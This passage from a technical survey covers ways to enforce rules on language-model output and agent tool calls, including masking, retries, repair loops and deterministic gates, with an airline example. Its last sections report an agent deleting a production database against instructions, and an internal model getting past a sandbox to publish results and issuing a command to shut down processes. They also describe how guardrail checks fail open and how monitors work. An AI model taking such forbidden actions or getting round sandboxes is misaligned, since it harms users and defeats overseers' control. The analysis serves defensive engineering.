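*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner example, adapted from earlier work. The output is a string of five binary digits, and a string that starts with 0 must be 00000. There are 17 valid strings. If the model assigns the same probability to every string, each valid one should have a probability of 1/17. With masking, the first digit is still 0 half the time, and every later digit must then be 0, so 00000 comes up half the time. Each of the other 16 valid strings has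 a probability of 1/32.

To get the right distribution, the engine would weight each allowed token by the chance that the model, continuing from there, ends up with a valid output:

*q\**(*t*) ∝ *p*(*t*) × P(valid output | text so far, *t*).

In the airline example, these weights are 0.9 × 0.01 and 0.1 × 1, which again give 8.3%. Computing the second factor exactly requires summing the probabilities of all valid continuations, which *GrammarRL* (2026) calls generally impractical. The paper proposes training the model with the grammar enforced and rewarding whole outputs, so that the model learns to choose better openings.

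Other methods leave the model unchanged and estimate the missing factor. The simplest is to let the model write freely and discard invalid outputs. This gives exactly the right distribution, but in the airline example it takes about nine attempts to get each valid reply, and no fixed number of attempts guarantees one. ASAp, a method from 2024, samples repeatedly and adjusts the probabilities as it goes. In tests by Özgü and colleagues, such sampling was up to 20 times slower than masking.

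Their own method, SHIM, does most of its computation in advance. They draw 1,000 unconstrained outputs for a grammar, record which are valid, and train a small model on them to predict validity from the candidate token and the engine's position in the grammar. SHIM then uses this prediction to adjust the masked probabilities at every step. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, and on average its outputs were four to five times closer than masking's to the right distribution, by a standard measure of difference. They were about ten times closer than ASAp's, so by these figures ASAp did worse than plain masking despite needing more computation. The tests covered database queries and a formal language for operations on bits, so results may differ for customer service replies.

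### Whether a required format harms reasoning

Masking may make a model's answers worse if it pushes the model towards text it wouldn't have chosen. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *Let Me Speak Freely?* and found that stricter formats generally did more harm on reasoning tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76% of a set of school maths problems in plain text and 49% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. On some classification tasks, though, JSON helped.

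Part of the loss came from the order of the fields. On one task, in the mode that forces valid JSON, every GPT-3.5 Turbo response put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before reasoning. According to Geng and colleagues, Will Kurt wrote a rebuttal that blamed the results on poor prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues repeated three of the tasks with Llama 3.1 8B, using Kurt's prompts and a schema that put the reasoning first. The model solved 80.1% of the maths problems without masking and between 81.6% and 83.8% with it, depending on the engine. Masking didn't lower the score on either of the other tasks.

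The two results are compatible if most of the harm comes from asking for the format rather than from the mask. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick tested this on maths, science and logic problems, with six open-weight models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced the format. The request therefore lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points and the mask lowered it by another 1.6, roughly the most that a better mask could recover.

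The request did not reduce accuracy on average for three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano. Masking did not reduce it for JSON either. But when GPT-5.4-nano had to answer competition maths problems in masked XML, another data format, its accuracy fell by 59 points. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints."

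In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) found a large loss for one of the same models, Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 88.7% of a set of hard maths problems in free text but only 52.5% in JSON. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% both ways. Fan's JSON instructions ran to 1,774 characters and asked for several fields, including the known values, the approach and a verification of each step, whereas *The Format Tax* used one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. When Fan asked Haiku for the same analysis in prose, it scored 80.7%, so the length of the instructions explains only part of the drop. Much of the rest came from the token limit, which cut off the long JSON answers. Truncation can't explain the whole loss, though, because GPT-4o-mini, an older model, lost 28 points even with four times the token limit.

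Fan argues that requiring a format does harm when the task is already hard for the model. The evidence fits this reasonably well, although most of it comes from prompts that asked for JSON and little of it concerns masks. Fan's argument also fits a broader study that Fan cites, in which the output format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios.

Both sides of the dispute would accept one remedy, letting the model reason before the format applies. In *The Format Tax*, the open-weight models answered in free text and then converted the answer in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, but it used roughly twice as many tokens and took longer.

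The same holds for tool calls. When Fan forced GPT-4o-mini to submit its answers through a tool call, the model wrote no reasoning first and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. GPT-4o, which was free to choose, usually reasoned in writing before making the call and did as well as in free text. The airline should therefore let its assistant work through a customer's request in ordinary text and apply the mask only once a tool call begins.

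## Blocking, retrying and rewriting after a violation is found

A mask can't enforce rule B (no promise of compensation), so the airline has to let the model write a reply and then have a judge or guard model check it. If the reply fails, the airline can withhold it, have the model write another, or edit it. The number of promises that still reach customers depends on the checker's errors and on how often the model breaks the rule. With retries, how often the model breaks the rule can matter more than the checker's errors.

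### What happens to the verdict

Mend Guardrails, a Python library that checks the requests and replies of language model applications, doesn't block violations by default. According to Mend's *Enforcement*, the library suppresses enforcement unless the developer sets `suppress_enforcement=False`. Until then, a violation only produces a result for the application to read, and the reply goes through. The result's `enforcement_triggered` field is true when a check finds a violation, even if nothing has stopped the reply.

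OpenAI's Guardrails library has very similar options and documentation but the opposite default. *Tripwires* explains that a violation raises an exception, which interrupts the application before it delivers the reply, unless the developer sets `suppress_tripwire=True`. Two applications with almost identical code can therefore treat the same violation differently. The simplest way for a team to check its own system is to feed it a reply that breaks the rule and see whether the reply is delivered.

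To see how much the choice matters, suppose an assistant sends 20,000 replies a day and breaks rule B in 2% of them. Its checker catches 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless replies. Each day it therefore flags 360 promises and 980 harmless replies, and misses 40 promises.

| Response to a flag | Promises delivered per day | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | 400 | Storage |
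| Alert staff | 400 | 1,340 replies for staff to read |
| Block the reply | 40 | 980 harmless replies withheld |

At two minutes per reply, reading the alerts would take about 45 hours of work a day. Staff could then write to the 360 customers and correct the promises.

### When the checker doesn't run

Sometimes a checker returns no verdict, perhaps because its model is unavailable or a developer mistyped the model's name. A system fails open if it then delivers the reply unchecked, and fails closed if it withholds it.

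Both libraries fail open by default, meaning that a check that crashes doesn't block anything. OpenAI's *Quickstart* calls this "Fail-Safe Mode". The name could mislead, because a crashed check returns the same `tripwire_triggered=False` as a check that found nothing wrong. Mend's *Error handling* describes the same default, but Mend's result also contains `execution_failed=True`, so an application can tell a crash from a pass. In either library, the developer can set `raise_guardrail_errors=True` to get an exception when a check crashes.

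With its default settings, OpenAI's library blocks the violations it finds but lets everything through when the checker breaks. If a mistyped name disables the airline's judge, the number of flags falls from 1,340 a day to zero, and someone who watches only that number may conclude that the assistant has improved. The airline should therefore count completed checks as well as flags.

Failing closed has a drawback too, because it blocks harmless replies. Suppose the judge is unavailable for 2% of replies, or 400 a day. About eight of these contain a promise, and the judge would have caught seven of them. Failing open delivers all eight, while failing closed stops them but also blocks 392 harmless replies. Many airlines would accept the eight promises, or keep a simpler checker in reserve. They would probably fail closed for rule C (no cancellation of an ineligible booking), because the airline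 may have sold the seat to someone else by the time anyone notices the mistake.

### The cost of blocking too much

Even when the checker runs, false alarms in the example make the airline withhold about 2.7 harmless replies for each promise it stops. If a better prompt cut the violation rate to 0.2%, that figure would rise to about 28, because a smaller share of flags is correct when violations are rarer. Blocking is worthwhile only if one promise harms the airline more than withholding that many harmless replies, so the case for it weakens as the model improves.

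The downside of withholding a reply depends on what the customer gets instead. If the application sends "Please call our service desk", the airline may have to answer up to 1,340 extra calls a day.

False alarms may also affect the same customers repeatedly. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested programs that language models had written to check the work of AI agents. Programs that rejected every output for their task, good or bad, accounted for 87.9% to 96.0% of false rejections, depending on the model that wrote them. In one batch of 222 programs, between 68 and 75 behaved this way.

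A false-alarm rate of 5% could mean that the airline loses one good reply in twenty on every topic, or that customers who ask how compensation works never get an answer because the judge treats any mention of the subject as a promise. The overall rate is the same in both cases, so the airline needs to break down its false alarms by topic.

### Retrying until the checker passes a reply

A system that retries discards a flagged reply and has the model write another until one passes, so a false alarm need not leave the customer without an answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) points out the appeal of this approach, which is that a program could keep generating outputs until one is correct, but also notes that checkers such as LLM judges sometimes pass incorrect outputs.

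An attempt can pass in two ways. For a violation rate *v*, catch rate *c* and false-alarm rate *f*, it can break the rule and escape detection, with probability *v*(1 − *c*), or it can keep the rule and avoid a false alarm, with probability (1 − *v*)(1 − *f*). The chance that it passes is the sum:

*P* = *v*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *v*)(1 − *f*).

Suppose that every attempt is independent of the others and has the same three rates. The chance that attempt *j* is the first to pass and also breaks the rule is then (1 − *P*)^(*j* − 1) × *v*(1 − *c*). Adding this up over all *j* gives

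residual violation rate = *v*(1 − *c*) / *P*,

and the expected number of attempts is 1/*P*. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves the same result for agents that retry each step until a checker accepts it.

The same formula applies to blocking. It holds for retries only because, under these assumptions, the new outputs have the same mix of good and bad replies as the old ones. The next table uses the same checker throughout, with a catch rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%.

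| Violation rate per attempt | Chance that an attempt passes | Residual violation rate | Expected attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 93% | 0.2% | 1.1 |
| 20% | 78% | 2.6% | 1.3 |
| 95% | 14% | 67% | 7.0 |
| 100% | 10% | 100% | 10 |

The loop works well at a violation rate of 20%. At 95%, with the same checker, two thirds of the replies that pass are violations. Out of 1,000 attempts, 950 break the rule, and the checker misses 95 of them. It also passes about 48 of the 50 that keep the rule.

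In the last row, the model can never comply, so every output the imperfect checker passes is a violation. This could happen if the assistant has to quote a help page that promises a voucher. Su and colleagues warn that instructions no output can satisfy may cause infinite retries, which happens if the checker never misses a violation. This checker misses some, so the loop ends after ten attempts on average and the customer receives the voucher promise.

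Reducing the model's violation rate can therefore help more than improving the checker. If a clearer prompt cut the violation rate from 95% to 20%, the residual rate would fall from 67% to 2.6%. The airline would have to raise the catch rate from 90% to 99.87% to get the same result by improving the catch rate alone.

Most systems limit the number of attempts. Under the same assumptions, a limit doesn't change the share of violations among the replies that pass, but it leaves some customers without a passing reply. With three attempts, 1% of customers get no passing reply when the violation rate is 20%, and 63% get none when it is 95%.

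Small residual rates also add up when an agent takes many steps. If each of ten steps has its own retry loop and a residual rate of 2.6%, about 23% of tasks will contain at least one violation.

### When attempts aren't independent

The assumption of independence is rarely true, because some messages are much more likely than others to provoke a promise. Suppose the model always makes a promise in reply to 20 out of 1,000 messages and never in reply to the other 980, for an overall violation rate of 2%. If the airline blocks flagged replies, it delivers about two promises. If it retries until a reply passes, all 20 customers who sent those messages eventually get a promise, the same number as without a checker.

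Real messages fall between these extremes. Suppose the violation rate is 20% for nine messages in ten and 95% for the rest. Then 3.8% of the replies that pass at the first attempt break the rule, compared with about 55% of those that pass at the fifth, because by then most of the messages with the lower violation rate have already received a reply that passed.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found this pattern in mathematical problems. Human experts rechecked answers that an automatic checker had accepted, and the share that were wrong was larger for problems that had needed more attempts. LLM judges given the same job underestimated the share of wrong answers. A low limit on attempts therefore excludes the least trustworthy replies as well as saving money.

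The checker's errors may not be independent either. If the judge doesn't recognise "I'm sure the airline will want to put this right" as a promise, it will probably miss the same phrase next time, and if the model often produces that phrase, a reply containing it will soon pass. If a checker instead rejects every good answer to a question, like the all-rejecting programs in *VerifierBench*, retries will only add cost.

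If a judge's verdicts vary randomly, a reply that breaks a rule can pass when it is resubmitted unchanged. If the judge catches a particular promise 90% of the time, and the model submits the same reply five times, the chance that it passes at least once is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). The application can prevent this by storing each verdict and reusing it for identical text.

Requiring two checks to pass helps only if they make different mistakes. At a violation rate of 95%, using two independent checkers as good as the one in the table would cut the residual rate from 67% to 17%, though the expected number of attempts would rise from 7 to 18. Running one judge twice is unlikely to achieve this, because the second run will tend to miss the same promises as the first.

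### Telling the model what went wrong

Before a retry, the system can add the rejected reply and an explanation of the problem to the context. Su and colleagues used their checker, NSVIF, to test how much the explanation matters. NSVIF judges each constraint in an instruction separately. They chose nine instructions that GPT-4.1 had failed to follow, each with two to ten constraints.

When NSVIF's feedback identified the violated constraint, all nine outputs passed in fewer than five rounds, and five of them in fewer than three. When the feedback indicated only that the output had failed, five passed in fewer than three rounds, one took 11, and the other three did not pass within the 15-round limit. Total word count and tone were among the constraints that took several rounds to satisfy.

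Nine instructions are too few to establish much. The two kinds of feedback led to different final results for only three of them, and if both worked equally well, all three failures would still come from the same kind of feedback a quarter of the time. The experiment also counted an output as a success when NSVIF found no violation, so a violation that NSVIF missed could look like a successful repair. In the main test, it missed about 5% of violations. At that rate, a model that never complied would have about a 20% chance of passing within four attempts. Such errors might explain one or two of the nine successes, but hardly all of them.

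*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) gives stronger evidence. A model answered 65 questions about what a machine must do under a set of written requirements, and a solver checked its answers. The experiment varied only the feedback the model received after the solver rejected an answer.

| Feedback after a rejection | First answer correct | Final answer correct |
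|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2% | 55.4% |
| A general rejection message | 53.8% | 58.5% |
| The violated requirement | 46.2% | 80.0% |
| The violated requirement and a counterexample | 46.2% | 98.5% |

The counterexample was a specific situation in which the model's answer was wrong. The first answers were about equally good in all four groups, so the large final differences must have come from the repairs.

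In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026), a model played a text adventure game and sometimes gave commands that the game didn't accept. It recovered much better when the feedback identified the faulty command and listed the ones the game would accept. Feedback that showed only where the error was didn't help enough. Prose feedback worked about as well as a structured record.

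For rule A (at most 120 words), the airline can easily follow this advice with feedback such as "Your reply has 134 words. Remove at least 14." For rule B, the feedback could quote the sentence that breaks the rule and suggest an approved alternative, such as "Our claims team will review your case." It shouldn't just object to a word such as "refund", because that would have the same drawback as banning the word.

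### How often repair succeeds

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how far models can repair their writing when the feedback is perfect. The study gave 19 models 1,440 writing tasks each, for a total of 27,360 attempted runs, and a program could check every task's rules. After each draft, the program listed all remaining violations, and the model could revise up to eight times to fix them.

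The tasks fell into three types. Exact-length tasks required an exact word count and certain phrases that had to stay in the text. Lexical tasks required particular words, sometimes in particular places. Compositional tasks combined a required number of sentences with banned words or limits on sentence length. The table shows how often some of the models succeeded, counting first drafts that were already right.

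| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 96.2% | 82.3% | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 43.0% | 65.4% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |

The two strongest models almost always succeed, so an airline that uses one of them and gives it exact feedback can expect retries to work for rules like rule A. A cheaper model may be a poor choice, and its size doesn't reliably predict how well it will do. Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, beat the much larger Qwen3 32B on two types of task and nearly matched it on the third.

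A repair can also break a rule that the previous draft kept. For example, a model may reach the right length by deleting a required phrase. Jiang and colleagues count a run as successful only if one draft satisfies every rule at once, so their figures account for such mistakes. The airline should repeat all its checks on each new reply, not only the check that failed.

Between 79% and 90% of unsuccessful runs, depending on the type of task, contained a draft identical to an earlier one, and many ended with the same text three times in a row. Of the runs that still hadn't succeeded after four revisions, those with more repetition were much less likely to succeed later, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the remaining error. The airline can therefore use repetition as a simple test for when to stop, though this doesn't prove that repetition causes failure.

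The researchers also tried to free stuck models by deleting the earlier drafts and feedback from the context, leaving only the task, the current draft and its violations. In stuck exact-length runs, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's chance of writing something new in the next revision by 42 percentage points, but its final success rate rose by only 11 points, to 22%. For GLM-4 9B, another small model, the success rate rose by 5 points, to 8%.

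A different model may repair a draft better than the model that wrote it. In a comparison on 240 exact-length tasks, Qwen3 14B repaired 16% of its own drafts, while Llama 3.1 8B repaired 85% of the same drafts. Llama was also better at repairing other models' drafts than its own. The airline could therefore use one model to talk to customers and another to rewrite the replies that fail, choosing the second by testing how well candidates repair drafts.

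These results don't show how repair would work for rule B, because the tasks all had rules that code can check and the feedback was always correct and complete. A judge that looks for promises will miss some and flag some harmless sentences, so the model will sometimes try to fix a reply that has nothing wrong with it.

### Repairs that do damage

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, studied loops in which both the checker and the repairs are unreliable. Let *b* be the probability that the current output is valid, *α* the chance that a repair fixes an invalid output, and *β* the chance that it spoils a valid one. One more repair then changes the probability that the output is valid by

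(1 − *b*)*α* − *bβ*.

The change is positive only if *b* is below *α*/(*α* + *β*). Above that point, another repair is expected to do more harm than good.

In the running airline example, only 27% of flagged replies contain a real promise, and the other 73% are harmless. Suppose a rewriting model removes 80% of the real promises. If it also adds a promise to more than about 29% of the harmless replies, customers will receive more promises than if the airline had delivered the flagged replies unchanged. A rate that high seems unlikely for a competent model, but the airline can measure it by having the model rewrite some harmless replies and asking people to label the results. If the application checks the rewritten replies before delivering them, it will also catch most of the new promises.

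Wu and colleagues measured much higher rates of damage when small models from 2023 and 2024 worked on maths, code and tool use. The next table gives results for 500 maths problems under deliberately difficult conditions, with a prompt that didn't suit the task. The checker voted eight times on each answer.

| Policy | Valid final answers | Average repairs |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 70.0% | 0 |
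| Repair until most votes accept the answer | 69.0% | 0.92 |
| Always repair five times | 11.6% | 5 |
| VRR-Stop | 72.2% | 0.72 |

VRR-Stop, the researchers' own method, estimates *α* and *β* from up to 300 labelled examples and repairs an answer only when the expected change is positive. Its advantage over making no repairs was too small to rule out chance.

The drop to 11.6% comes from a policy that keeps rewriting answers after the checker has accepted them. Stopping at the first acceptance avoids most of this damage, but it brought no improvement here. Under more favourable conditions, five repairs raised the share of valid answers from 74.0% to 87.5%. A system should therefore keep the earlier version instead of assuming that the latest one is best, though these results don't show that repair usually fails.

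The risk seems to be greater when a model checks its own work. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models doing this often failed to recognise their correct answers, and on average their corrections spoiled more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones. The airline should at least use a separate model as the judge and measure its errors first.

### Acting before or after the reply is complete

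Lee and colleagues, who designed a way to attach constraints to database queries, distinguish reactive enforcement, which checks the complete response and tries to recover from any violation, from proactive enforcement, which acts while the model is still writing. One of their examples is a hospital query that summarises a patient's medical history and must leave out test results.

If the summary mentions a test result, a reactive system can retry with feedback. It can also add examples of earlier summaries that passed, switch to a more powerful model, or give the model more time to reason. These options help when the first model keeps making the same mistake, because they change how likely the next output is to break the rule.

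Constrained decoding and sentence-by-sentence checks both act before the summary is finished. Checking each sentence avoids writing the rest of a summary that the system would have to discard. The check can also run while the model continues writing, so only summaries with a violation take longer, but the system then needs a way to handle the text written in the meantime.

Lee and colleagues also propose ways to make checking more efficient. The system checks each output as soon as it exists, and orders the checks by the resources they use and how often outputs pass them. The airline would count words before calling the judge, so the judge never evaluates a reply that is already too long. The paper doesn't measure how well these ideas work. They also treat any check made by ordinary code as completely reliable, which is true only if the code expresses the intended rule.

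Constraints can also conflict. In another example from the paper, a query requires a full account of a patient's conditions but forbids personal information. If diagnosis dates and doctors' names count as personal, no answer can satisfy both constraints. Lee and colleagues suggest checking for such conflicts before running the query and letting the user prioritize one constraint or narrow its scope.

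The airline could create a similar conflict by requiring every reply about a cancelled flight to include a 150-word legal notice. Any such reply would exceed rule A's limit of 120 words. An accurate word counter would reject every attempt that includes the notice, and feedback about the length would only make the model more likely to shorten the notice. The airline would have to exclude the notice from the word count or send it as a separate message.

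## Stopping forbidden actions before they take effect

An application can discard a bad reply before the customer sees it, but a tool call changes the booking as soon as it runs. The check for rule C (no cancellation of an ineligible booking) therefore has to finish before the call runs. A gate performs this check on each proposed call and refuses the forbidden ones.

### How a gate decides

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function:

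*g*(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}.

The function is deterministic, reads the database without changing it and uses no language model. If the gate allows the call, the tool runs as usual. Otherwise, the tool does not run, and the model receives the reason for the refusal instead of the tool's result.

For rule C, the current time counts as part of the state. The gate allows a cancellation if

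(now − time of booking ≤ 24 hours) or (the airline has cancelled the flight) or (cabin = business),

and otherwise rejects it. Suppose a customer bought an economy ticket 30 hours ago for a flight that is running to schedule, but tells the assistant "I only booked it this morning."

1. The assistant believes the customer and writes a call to the cancellation tool with the booking reference.
2. The application passes the call to the gate before it contacts the booking system.
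3. The gate looks up the reference and finds an economy booking, 30 hours old, on a flight that the airline hasn't cancelled.
4. All three conditions are false, so the gate rejects the call.
5. The application tells the model that the booking is too old to cancel and that no other ground applies. The model can then explain this to the customer.

The customer's false claim has no effect on the decision because the gate never reads the conversation. For the same reason, the time of booking must come from the database, not from an argument the model fills in. The decision is also valid only for the state the gate read. If the gate approves a cancellation one minute before the 24-hour limit and the request then waits ten minutes in a queue, the airline will cancel an ineligible booking. The check should therefore run immediately before the cancellation, ideally in the same database transaction.

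### An experiment with four gates

Reddy and colleagues tested gates on the airline tasks in τ²-Bench, where the booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the policy forbids it. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. A run counted as a success if it passed the benchmark's own evaluation, which checks the final state of the database.

In 78% of the observed failures, the database ended up wrong but no tool had returned an error. These silent failures are hard to fix with retries because the record contains nothing that would trigger one.

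The researchers then added four gates and ran each of the 50 tasks five times with and without them. They repeated the experiment with new random seeds and 15 runs per task, and tried the gates on GPT-5.2, a much stronger model.

| Agent | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, replication | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
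| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

GPT-4o-mini also became more consistent. Without gates it succeeded in all five runs on 8% of tasks, and with them on 26%.

The replication makes it unlikely that the gain came from lucky runs. But it used the same 50 tasks, and the researchers had written the gates for that policy, so it doesn't show how well the gates would work on new tasks. The 95% interval for the gain was about 4 to 21 percentage points in both experiments, because tripling the runs added no tasks. For GPT-5.2 the interval was 0.4 to 20.8 points, and nobody has replicated that result.

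Most of the gain came from tasks where a gate refused something. On the 26 such tasks, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The gates also did not prevent most silent failures. If the 78% applies to the 176 failed runs in the first experiment, about 137 were silent, but the gates produced only 31 more successes.

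### How often the gates were right

The researchers compared the refusals with the benchmark's reference solutions and counted a refusal as correct if the reference solution also avoided the call. This audit covered several runs and included a fifth gate, for basic economy bookings, that they left out of the final set. The last column shows how success changed when they removed one gate from the set of five.

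| Gate | What it is meant to refuse | Correct refusals | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling an ineligible booking | 161 of 161 (100%) | −2 points |
| Read before write | Changing a record that the agent hasn't looked up | 70 of 90 (78%) | +3 points |
| Baggage | Mispricing or removing bags against the policy | 2 of 42 (5%) | +3 points |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 of 9 (100%) | +4 points |
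| Basic economy (not in the final set) | – | 15 of 18 (83%) | +6 points |

The baggage gate shows that deterministic code can be wrong almost every time. It blocked 40 changes that the reference solutions required. A company that assumed its gates were correct because they didn't use a language model would have missed these errors.

Reddy and colleagues credit nearly all of the improvement to the cancellation gate, which enforces almost the same rule as rule C. The gate's record of refusals supports this, but the last column supports it only weakly. Removing the gate lowered success by only 2 points, and removing a gate responsible for a 12-point gain should lower it by more. Removing the passenger-count gate raised success by 4 points, even though all its refusals were correct, so differences of this size may be mostly noise.

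The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of blocking a call from the effect of explaining why. The model may have recovered partly because the refusal reminded it of the rule. A more forceful prompt might have achieved some of that gain, but the researchers didn't test one. They point out that such a prompt wouldn't help when the customer lies about the facts. In one task of this kind, agents with gates succeeded in all 16 runs, while those without did so in at most one of 16.

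### Where gates add little

A gate can prevent a silent violation only if the tool would otherwise have carried it out. In τ²-Bench's retail tasks, many tools check the rules themselves and return an error when a request breaks one. With gates added to eight of these tasks, successes fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a bug that made a gate refuse corrected requests the tool would have accepted.

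The result was similar on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use. A gate that checked whether the requested tool existed never refused anything in 200 tasks, because the agent made other kinds of mistakes. An airline that controls its own booking system could put rule C inside the cancellation tool, as the retail tools do with their rules, so that it also covers requests from other software.

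### What happens after a refusal

Refusing a call enforces the rule but doesn't complete the customer's task. On the tasks where gates refused calls, GPT-4o-mini still failed two thirds of its runs. In one task it repeatedly met the same refusal, never found a permitted alternative, and failed all five runs. On three of the tasks where gates refused calls, GPT-5.2 did worse with gates than without them, which suggests that gates chosen for one model can hinder another.

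The airline should therefore track completed tasks as well as refusals. If a customer's booking can't be cancelled, the assistant should politely explain why, but an assistant that keeps resubmitting the cancellation never gives that explanation.

### When the prompt already contains the policy

Some systems check a plan before a person acts on it. *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that help a security team respond to attacks on a financial company's computers. For each of 200 real incidents, a model recommended steps from a list of five. Two of the steps, isolating a computer from the network and restoring it to service, needed approval. A deterministic program removed either step from the plan if the incident record contained no approval for it.

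The researchers tried two prompts. Both listed the five steps and marked the ones that needed approval, but only one stated the company's rules. The table shows the share of plans that contained a violation before the program checked them.

| Model | Rules not in the prompt | Rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.0% | 47.0% |

Adding the rules made one model slightly better and the other much worse. These rates may overstate the danger, since the list had no step for requesting approval. When a computer seemed to need restoring, a model could only recommend the restore outright or leave it out.

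Barbieri and colleagues report that violation rates fell towards zero after the program removed 466 steps, 431 of them restorations. This follows from the design, because the same program defined the violations and removed them. The researchers also found that no plan lost a step that the human analysts had taken, but this test was easy to pass because the analysts' records contained no restorations. The result shows that the check is consistent, but gives little evidence about how it would affect a plan that needed one of the removed steps.

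*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared written rules with a gate for coding agents, which write and run software. With the gate in front of a simulated online service, agents attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, three times without a rules file and twice with one, and the gate blocked them all. In runs with no gate and a file on an unrelated subject, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45. Because of a scripting error, Dhuri never tested the rules file without the gate on this service, so the study doesn't show whether the file would have prevented any of these requests.

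### Rules about a sequence of actions

Some rules depend on what happened before a tool call. Instructions for coding agents from Databricks, a data company, require the agent to stop if its command-line tool is older than a certain version. In one recorded run, the version check didn't confirm a suitable version, and the agent deployed the software anyway. The deployment command looks the same whether or not the check succeeded, so a gate needs a record of earlier calls to enforce the rule.

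*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for such rules. A language model translates the written instructions into formal rules, and a program converts the agent's tool calls into a list of events. A solver then checks whether the next call would break a rule.

The researchers compared VIGIL with three alternatives on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which contained a violation. Two of them, AgentSpec (the rule language described earlier) and Progent (which sets permissions for each tool), check one tool call at a time. The third, an LLM judge using Claude Opus 4.6, read each run in full.

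| System | Violations caught (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 (96%) | 8 (10%) |
| LLM judge | 48 (67%) | 5 (6%) |
| Progent | 40 (56%) | 47 (59%) |
| AgentSpec | 34 (47%) | 12 (15%) |

VIGIL's advantage depends on the kind of rule. On AgentDojo, a benchmark where most violations are visible in a single call, VIGIL caught 298 violations with 35 false alarms, and the judge caught 297 with 34. On SafeAgentBench, a test for household robots, VIGIL and AgentSpec did about equally well. An airline whose rules concern single calls would gain little from VIGIL.

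Some of VIGIL's mistakes came from translating instructions into rules. One set of instructions restricted bulk changes to a calendar, but the translated rule left out "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an ordinary change to one event. VIGIL also misses violations inside a script, because it checks only the call that starts the script.

All these figures come from recorded runs, so they don't show how agents would have reacted to a refusal. VIGIL also wrote its rules using the names of tools and files that appeared in each run. Some of those names wouldn't have appeared yet in live use, which could make translation harder. VIGIL took an average of 4.4 seconds per run, almost all of it for translation. A company could avoid most of that delay by storing the translated rules.

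Li and colleagues also ran VIGIL on 216 runs with instructions published by companies such as Nvidia, Databricks and Microsoft. It raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 of them. In one confirmed case, the agent overwrote a file despite an instruction never to overwrite it.

### Incidents with deployed agents

In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted the production database of an app that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes without his permission. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company was separating development databases from production ones. Limiting what the agent can reach protects the data even when the agent doesn't follow an instruction.

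OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on a task for very long periods. While trying to improve a result in a public contest, the model was instructed to post its findings only to Slack, the company's internal chat. It instead followed the contest's instructions to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, even though OpenAI had set up a sandbox to block outside access.

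OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. The sandbox was meant to act as a gate but failed because of a vulnerability.

In other cases, each of the model's steps looked acceptable, but together they led to something that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model and trained it to remember instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue, but a pause can't undo steps the model has already taken.

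To test the new safeguards, OpenAI recreated situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were low-severity. One missed command would have tried to shut down every process the model was allowed to stop, but it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited internal access and said in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It published neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't tell how much the monitor contributed.

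A monitor can also go on recording without alerting anyone, as OpenAI disclosed in October 2026.

### Classifiers that approve or block actions

A coding agent can run almost any command, and whether a command is forbidden often depends on what the user meant. Nobody can write a short function that checks for this, so developers have traditionally asked the user to approve each command. This works badly when requests are frequent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

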